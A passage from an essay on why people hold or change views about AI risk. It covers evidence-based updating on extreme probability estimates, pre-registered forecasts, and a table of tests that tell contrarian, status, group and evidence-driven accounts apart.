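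Someone reasoning honestly also needs very strong evidence to shift an estimate very close to zero or one. In the same discussion, the sceptic put the chance that one person or AI agent would gain more power than everyone else combined within ten years at below 0.001%. He called this "just a guess", though one he endorsed, and another commenter found such confidence "pretty wild" in a field that changes so quickly. To raise an estimate from 0.001% to 1%, he would need evidence about a thousand times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't, and someone at 99.999% would need equally strong evidence against the danger to come down to 99%. How they reached such figures is therefore a better test of motive than whether they change their estimates after one incident.

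Both camps could write down their expectations before the next generation of systems arrives. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project did this for a few events, and Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics could do it for the results of specific tests. If someone then changed their estimate as promised when the results came in, while their friends did not, that would be the best evidence that they were following the argument.

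The table sets out what each account predicts for the tests above, and what could mislead us in each.

| Test | Contrarian account | Status account | Group account | Evidence account | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view becomes respectable | Early holders leave or become more extreme | New people arrive after the prestige does | People move with their own group, sometimes in opposite directions | Different groups move together after relevant events | Prestige and evidence rose together in 2026; groups hear different news |
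| Costly choices | Fewer resign once resigning is common | Sacrifices are public and bring admiration | People give up outside rewards but keep their place in the group | Some sacrifices stay private | Believers value future money less; private sacrifices are hard to find |
| Late converts of high standing | They convert while the view is rare and later move on | Eminent people voice the simple fear and middling ones avoid it | A change of friends comes before the change of view | Less famous people with the same evidence move too | Eminent people can speak more freely; converts may misremember their reasons |
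| Signed against anonymous answers | Little difference, but answers move away from any stated majority | Anonymous answers are less extreme | Less extreme if loyalty affects only speech, unchanged if it affects belief | No difference | People may doubt that their answers are anonymous |
| Payment for accuracy | Unclear | Paid answers are less extreme | As for anonymity | Little difference | Payment also makes people think harder; nobody can be paid for predicting extinction |
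| Response to new results | Resists the reading that most people accept | Follows the audience's reaction | Adopts the group's reading | Changes as promised beforehand, in either direction | Both sides can often explain the same event; very extreme estimates move slowly even with honest reasoning |
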